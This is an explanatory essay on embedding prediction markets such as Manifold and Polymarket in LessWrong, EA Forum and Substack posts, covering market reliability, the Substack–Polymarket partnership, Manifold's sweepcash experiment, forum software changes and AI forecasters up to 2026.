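*Manifold markets isn't very good* argued that users had too many ways to get rich on Manifold without forecasting well. The site gave out mana for asking popular questions. People could bet on whether they would finish a task and then finish it. "Whalebait" markets were only about how much the richest users would spend. Users could also profit from questions whose answers were already in the news.

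Someone posting as Manifold user replied that most of this was out of date because, after changes in 2024, creators had to fund their own markets, Manifold had stopped lending mana, and the large whalebait markets had effectively disappeared. The commenter also defended creators who resolve their own questions, estimating that about one in twenty big markets had a problem with its criteria. By comparison, Metaculus had cancelled three of the fifty questions in one of its competitions.

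The objection that Manifold's user base is narrow is harder to answer. In an informal survey that Rasooly and Rozzi cite, its users were mostly male and American, leaned Democratic, and were often interested in the rationalist movement around LessWrong. If they share a mistaken view of AI, trading among themselves won't necessarily correct it. An embed on LessWrong would then show the forum's readers an opinion much like their own.

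McCluskey defends play money partly on legal grounds. Because Manifold's mana isn't money, the site could let anyone open a market on anything, which American regulation made very hard for real-money sites. McCluskey also thought manipulation was rare, since experienced traders with good records held enough mana to dominate newcomers. That made prices good enough for many ordinary decisions, though not for ones affecting billions of dollars. *Play Money And Reputation Systems*, on Astral Codex Ten, called play money "a reputation system in disguise", because profits reflect a trader's forecasting skill.

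Mana also evidently had value to its owners beyond the game. When Manifold announced in April 2024 that it would cut mana's value in charitable donations by a factor of ten after a short period at the old rate, the number of donations to one popular fund rose more than a hundredfold within a week. The defence is fairly convincing for markets that attract experienced traders. It is much weaker for a market with two bettors, where there may be nobody with a good record to set the price.

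### Distant questions about AI

Almost all of this evidence comes from questions that resolved within months or a few years. It applies reasonably well to a market on whether a bill will pass this session or whether a company will release a model by December, but much less well to a market on AGI by 2040.

Long-range markets that have already resolved are a biased sample of all long-range markets. A market on AGI by 2040 can resolve YES on any day before then but can't resolve NO until the deadline, so markets where the event came early are overrepresented. Among markets that lasted about a year, the analysis of resolved markets found that prices a few days after opening carried essentially no information beyond the base rate. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) found that calibration on Kalshi and Polymarket also varied with the subject and the time left. Rasooly and Rozzi left out questions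 that would resolve after 2025, and thought that very long-range ones might be easier to manipulate.

Slow returns can distort prices even when traders expect to be alive to collect. McCluskey found a market at 7% on whether medicine would master head transplants within ten years. Betting NO looked nearly certain to win, but it meant tying up Ṁ93 for a decade to gain Ṁ7, so the price could stay too high. The critic and the defender of Manifold agreed that this was a serious problem for long-range markets. Similarly, a distant AI catastrophe may be priced at 7% only because traders would gain too little mana by correcting the price.

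### A new number under an old argument

Suppose that in March a writer embeds a market on whether Congress will pass a licensing law for AI developers this year, and the market stands at 30%. The writer argues that the true chance is 50% and tells readers to buy YES, for an expected profit of 0.20 per share.

By September the panel shows 70%. The writer's complaint that traders are underestimating the law still appears above it, and now looks like a mistake. A reader who accepts the writer's 50% should buy NO, the opposite of what the post recommends, because it costs 0.30 and has an expected profit of 0.20. In March the writer's estimate was higher than the market's, but a new reader sees one that is lower, from a writer who doesn't seem to know it. The panel alone also doesn't show whether news about the bill caused the change. In the small pool from the earlier example, one bet of about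 Ṁ87 would move the price from 30% to 70%.

The writer can prevent most of the confusion by adding a sentence beside the embed, such as "On 3 March 2026 this market stood at 30%, with 25 traders." If a post lacks such a sentence, readers can open the market on Manifold and check its chart for the probability on the day of publication.

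## Rival embeds, rebuilt forums and AI forecasters, 2024 to 2026

Until mid-2024, Substack writers who wanted a live market in a post had few options besides Manifold, because links to the larger real-money sites did not seem to embed. That July, Substack announced embeds for Polymarket, where people bet with cryptocurrency. Writers could paste a link to a single market into the editor to get a panel that updated with the latest odds. Polymarket also started a newsletter on Substack, about three months before the American presidential election.

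Nieman Lab's *There’s a 77% chance you’re gonna see more news betting* (2024) described the comments under the announcement as overwhelmingly negative. One commenter asked whether "prediction markets" was a euphemism for online gambling. Polymarket argued in the first issue of its newsletter that markets are a defence against misinformation because they reward people who predict well and punish those who don't.

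### Polymarket inside the editor

In February 2026 Substack greatly expanded its Polymarket integration. Writers can now search for markets without leaving the editor and put them in Notes, which are short posts like those on X. The technology analyst Azeem Azhar used one in a Note about how Anthropic's research progress had changed traders' expectations of AI models. One in five of Substack's 250 highest-earning publications had used the earlier version, although this figure doesn't measure how often they used it.

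The search tool is much like the button that LessWrong's users wanted for the Elicit widget in 2020, but it covers only one company's markets. A writer who prefers Manifold still has to remember to go there, find the market and copy the link.

Polymarket also joined Substack's sponsorship programme. Polymarket pays selected writers to include markets in their stories, according to *Prediction markets are invading everything*, Sources' interview with Substack's chief executive, Chris Best. A writer may therefore have added a panel because the price was useful, because Polymarket was paying, or for both reasons.

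The strongest objections came from journalists. Brian Moritz, who writes about sports media, argued in Sports Media Guy's *Why the Polymarket/Substack partnership is bad* that the deal was no different from a partnership with a sports betting company. According to Awful Announcing, his main worry is that a journalist could bet on news before publishing it, or write a story to move the odds. Play money largely removes the financial motive, but not the problem of creators resolving their own markets.

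Polymarket had announced the deal with the slogan "Journalism is better when it's backed by live markets". In *The Substack x Polymarket gamble*, Kate Lindsay, who writes a newsletter about the internet, did not object to the two companies working together, but was annoyed by the suggestion that they were doing it for journalists, after years of supposed rescues of the industry that had ended in layoffs. Tedium (2026) reported that Dave Karpf, another Substack writer, called the partnership "particularly toxic for writers" and decided to leave Substack.

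The companies respond that market odds help people understand what may happen. Best told Sources that he had used Polymarket's odds on a US ban of TikTok to plan Substack's response. An interviewee in the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) said that people who bet on an event will go to the news to learn more about it, but thought the deals were mostly free publicity for the markets.

CJR's *The Problem with Binding News and Prediction Markets* (2026) explains why that publicity is valuable. Polymarket and Kalshi want federal regulators to treat them as financial exchanges, while several states want to treat them as gambling businesses. Sports betting makes up most of the activity on platforms like Kalshi, so markets on politics and economics help the companies' case, as do news outlets that quote them. Best's example is a decent argument for quoting market prices, but not for paying writers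 to quote them.

### What "exclusive" covers

Polymarket called the deal an "exclusive partnership" that lets authors "natively integrate" its markets, according to *Substack isn’t just known for “platforming and monetizing Nazis” now*. When Sources asked why Substack had not integrated Kalshi too, Best said only that he had wanted a partnership that "worked really well". He did not discuss the financial terms.

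The exclusivity therefore seems to cover the built-in tools and perhaps the sponsorship. In announcing the deal, neither company said that Substack would stop converting links from other sites, and Manifold Markets' help page listed Substack among the sites that supported its embeds in 2024. A pasted Manifold link probably still becomes a panel, but neither company has confirmed this since the deal. A writer can check by pasting one into a draft.

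### Manifold tries real money and gives it up

Manifold was trying to become somewhat more like Polymarket while Polymarket was moving onto Substack. Co-founder Austin Chen left in April 2024, explaining in *Will I regret leaving Manifold?* that the product was stable and further work felt like "pushing pixels around for minor gain". The next month, Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 5/13/24* (2024) reported that growth and revenue were unimpressive and that Manifold would switch to a "sweepstakes" model.

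Most American states ban gambling or require a licence for it, but have looser rules for prize draws. A sweepstakes site sells play money and gives away a second currency that users can bet and redeem for cash. Manifold called its version sweepcash and gave it out with purchases, for signing up and for using the site on consecutive days. According to the encyclopedia article *Manifold (prediction market)*, betting with sweepcash began in September 2024 and ended on 28 March 2025.

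Manifold closed its sweepstakes gradually. It first stopped issuing sweepcash, while markets due to close by 3 March continued as usual. This confused some traders in Manifold's own market on how long real-money betting would remain possible, and one thought the sweepstakes markets had already closed.

Stephen Grugett, Manifold's chief executive, gave two reasons for shutting down sweepcash in a letter to investors. American regulators had become much more permissive about election and sports markets, so there was less need for a workaround, and companies like Kalshi were better placed to benefit. More importantly, fewer people used sweepcash than he had hoped. It made the site confusing, and users associated Manifold so strongly with play money that they found it hard to adapt. Grugett wrote that after the shutdown, the share of new visitors who became users started rising for the first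 time in months.

Manifold now had a team of three. Grugett planned to earn money from a job board and forecasting tournaments sponsored by technology and finance companies, since many of Manifold's active users worked at such companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. He also wanted Manifold to become the leading platform for AI forecasting and discussion. Sinclair Chen, who had announced the forum embeds in 2022, was by then running Manifold's dating site as a separate business.

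Grugett soon returned to real money, though not on Manifold. In autumn 2025 he and Ian Philips, also of Manifold, founded MNX, an exchange for contracts on AI company valuations, the price of computing power and scores on AI tests. DigitalToday reports that MNX raised $6.4 million. Astral Codex Ten reported in March 2026 that when Scott Alexander asked Grugett why he was starting something new, he cited hedging. A company that will need to rent a lot of computing power next year can buy a contract that pays out if the rent goes up, and may accept a small loss on average for that protection. A payout in mana wouldn't help the company because it can't be used to pay the rent.

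It is hard to tell how Manifold was doing in late 2026. The site was active in June, when its market *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* had 248 traders and put the chance of Anthropic selling shares to the public that year at 94%. Anthropic did so in November. But those traders were spread over a long list of possible events, so far fewer people may have set any one price. Manifold clearly still attracts AI forecasts, but this doesn't show whether it leads the field or how much of its chief executive's time MNX takes.

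### New software on the forums

LessWrong introduced a new editor for everyone in March 2026 after testing it with volunteers. Its developers wanted to more quickly add features for working with AI while keeping existing features, including custom embeds. According to *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, existing posts and drafts stay on the previous editor, so LessWrong did not have to convert the market panels in them.

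Writers can also now build widgets, small HTML and JavaScript programs that run inside a post. Putting Manifold's embed code in a widget may be a second way to embed a market. The market might show its price without allowing bets, because LessWrong runs widgets in a sandbox, a frame with restricted permissions. Those restrictions also apply to any frame inside the sandbox, and depending on the settings they can prevent a reader from logging in.

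The EA Forum's change was riskier for old panels. The Forum had shared LessWrong's code for years, but by 2026 it had less than one full-time engineer, and the old code was slow to fix and expensive to run. In June it moved its home page and post page to completely new code, with the remaining pages to follow over 12 to 18 months. The post page displays the embeds in every post, so a mistake there could break panels from 2022 as well as new ones.

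For a reader to see an embedded market, the editor first has to turn the pasted link into a frame. If it doesn't, the writer gets an ordinary link, but older posts are unaffected. When someone later opens the post, the forum's page has to display the stored frame, and Manifold has to still serve a page at that address and allow other sites to show it. If either fails, the market can disappear from posts that worked for years.

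This happened on a large scale in late 2020, when Facebook changed how other sites requested its content. The change broke essentially all automatic Facebook and Instagram embeds on WordPress sites, according to Pugpig, which makes publishing tools. Some editors also have to fetch information from the linked site before creating an embed. Bot protection can block this request, leaving only the link, according to a reply in *No more automatic embed cards for Medium or Instagram?* on the support forum for the newsletter software Ghost.

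The EA Forum's move caused a similar problem with crossposting. One user got a login error when trying to copy a post to LessWrong. With help from an AI model, the user traced the error to the new code, which was receiving the login requests but did not yet support crossposting. The old code still supported it and handled the same request correctly when the user sent it there.

Neither forum announced that it was dropping Manifold. LessWrong aimed to keep custom embeds and decided to leave old posts alone, so new Manifold links probably still embed there and old panels probably still load. There is less evidence for the EA Forum, whose developers warned that some bugs would slip through and asked users to report them. Opening an old post there will show whether its panel still works.

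### Probabilities without a market

A writer in late 2026 can also get a forecast without a market. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on standard questions, based on results from the ForecastBench test and a Metaculus tournament. Most of these forecasters are ordinary AI models inside a program that guides them through a long research process and lets them hand parts of the work to other copies of the model.

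Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, tried an AI forecaster from FutureSearch, the company that had tested an early system against crowd forecasts in 2024. He asked it how likely the US rate of colds and similar infections was to halve by 2040. The forecast took five minutes, cost $8 and cited 212 sources. It put the probability at 7%. Its reasons included that more than 200 viruses cause colds and that few people would regularly use a nasal spray to prevent a mild illness. A competing AI gave 8.8%, and an expert human forecaster gave 5% to 10%.

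Agreement doesn't show that the answer is right, since all three could share the same mistake, and nobody can check until 2040. But agreement is useful to a writer whose question has no market, because a new Manifold market would provide little information until people traded in it.

The Forecasting Research Institute found in about 2025 that AIs did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask what will happen if something else does, than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement. Conditional questions are often the ones that matter for policy, but markets handle them awkwardly because they have to return everyone's stakes if the condition isn't met.

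Even a correct conditional forecast may not answer the writer's real question. Suppose a forecaster gives these probabilities for an election and the economy the year after:

| | Bad economy | Good economy |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats win | 30% | 20% |
| Republicans win | 10% | 40% |

The chance of a bad economy is 0.30 / 0.50 = 60% if the Democrats win and 0.10 / 0.50 = 20% if the Republicans do. That doesn't mean electing Democrats harms the economy, because a recession before the vote could turn voters against a Republican government and continue into the next year. To account for this, an AI could forecast separately for a good and a bad economy before the election, then compare the parties within each case. Ten such yes-or-no factors would produce 1,024 combinations, far too many for human forecasters but feasible for an AI at some extra cost. One company already does something similar,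 although nobody has yet studied how well it works.

The other weak subject is AI itself. In summer 2026, top forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, by the end of the year. OpenAI published a solution to one in September. Events with a 5% chance sometimes happen, so this case alone proves little, but Alexander writes that both human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. A human crowd on Manifold won't necessarily do better.

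A market adds a place for other people to disagree. Readers can ask traders for their reasons, as one LessWrong user did with those betting against California's AI bill. AI forecasters also produce reasons, but they lose nothing if they are wrong. A writer can also run an AI forecaster several times and publish only the most convenient answer, whereas Manifold's chart keeps every price.

AI forecasters can also trade in markets. One founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, so some real-money prices may already reflect a good deal of AI forecasting. Traders have much less reason to use AI in small Manifold markets. Alexander's $8 forecast cost about eighty times what a trader could once earn by correcting one LessWrong Annual Review market.

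According to *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)*, LessWrong requires writers to put AI-written text in a block labelled with the model's name, but this doesn't apply to code in a widget. A writer could therefore show an AI's probability in an unlabelled widget that looks much like a market. If the writer instead opened a Manifold market at the AI's 7% and embedded it, readers could challenge the number by trading, though few traders would want to tie up mana until 2040.
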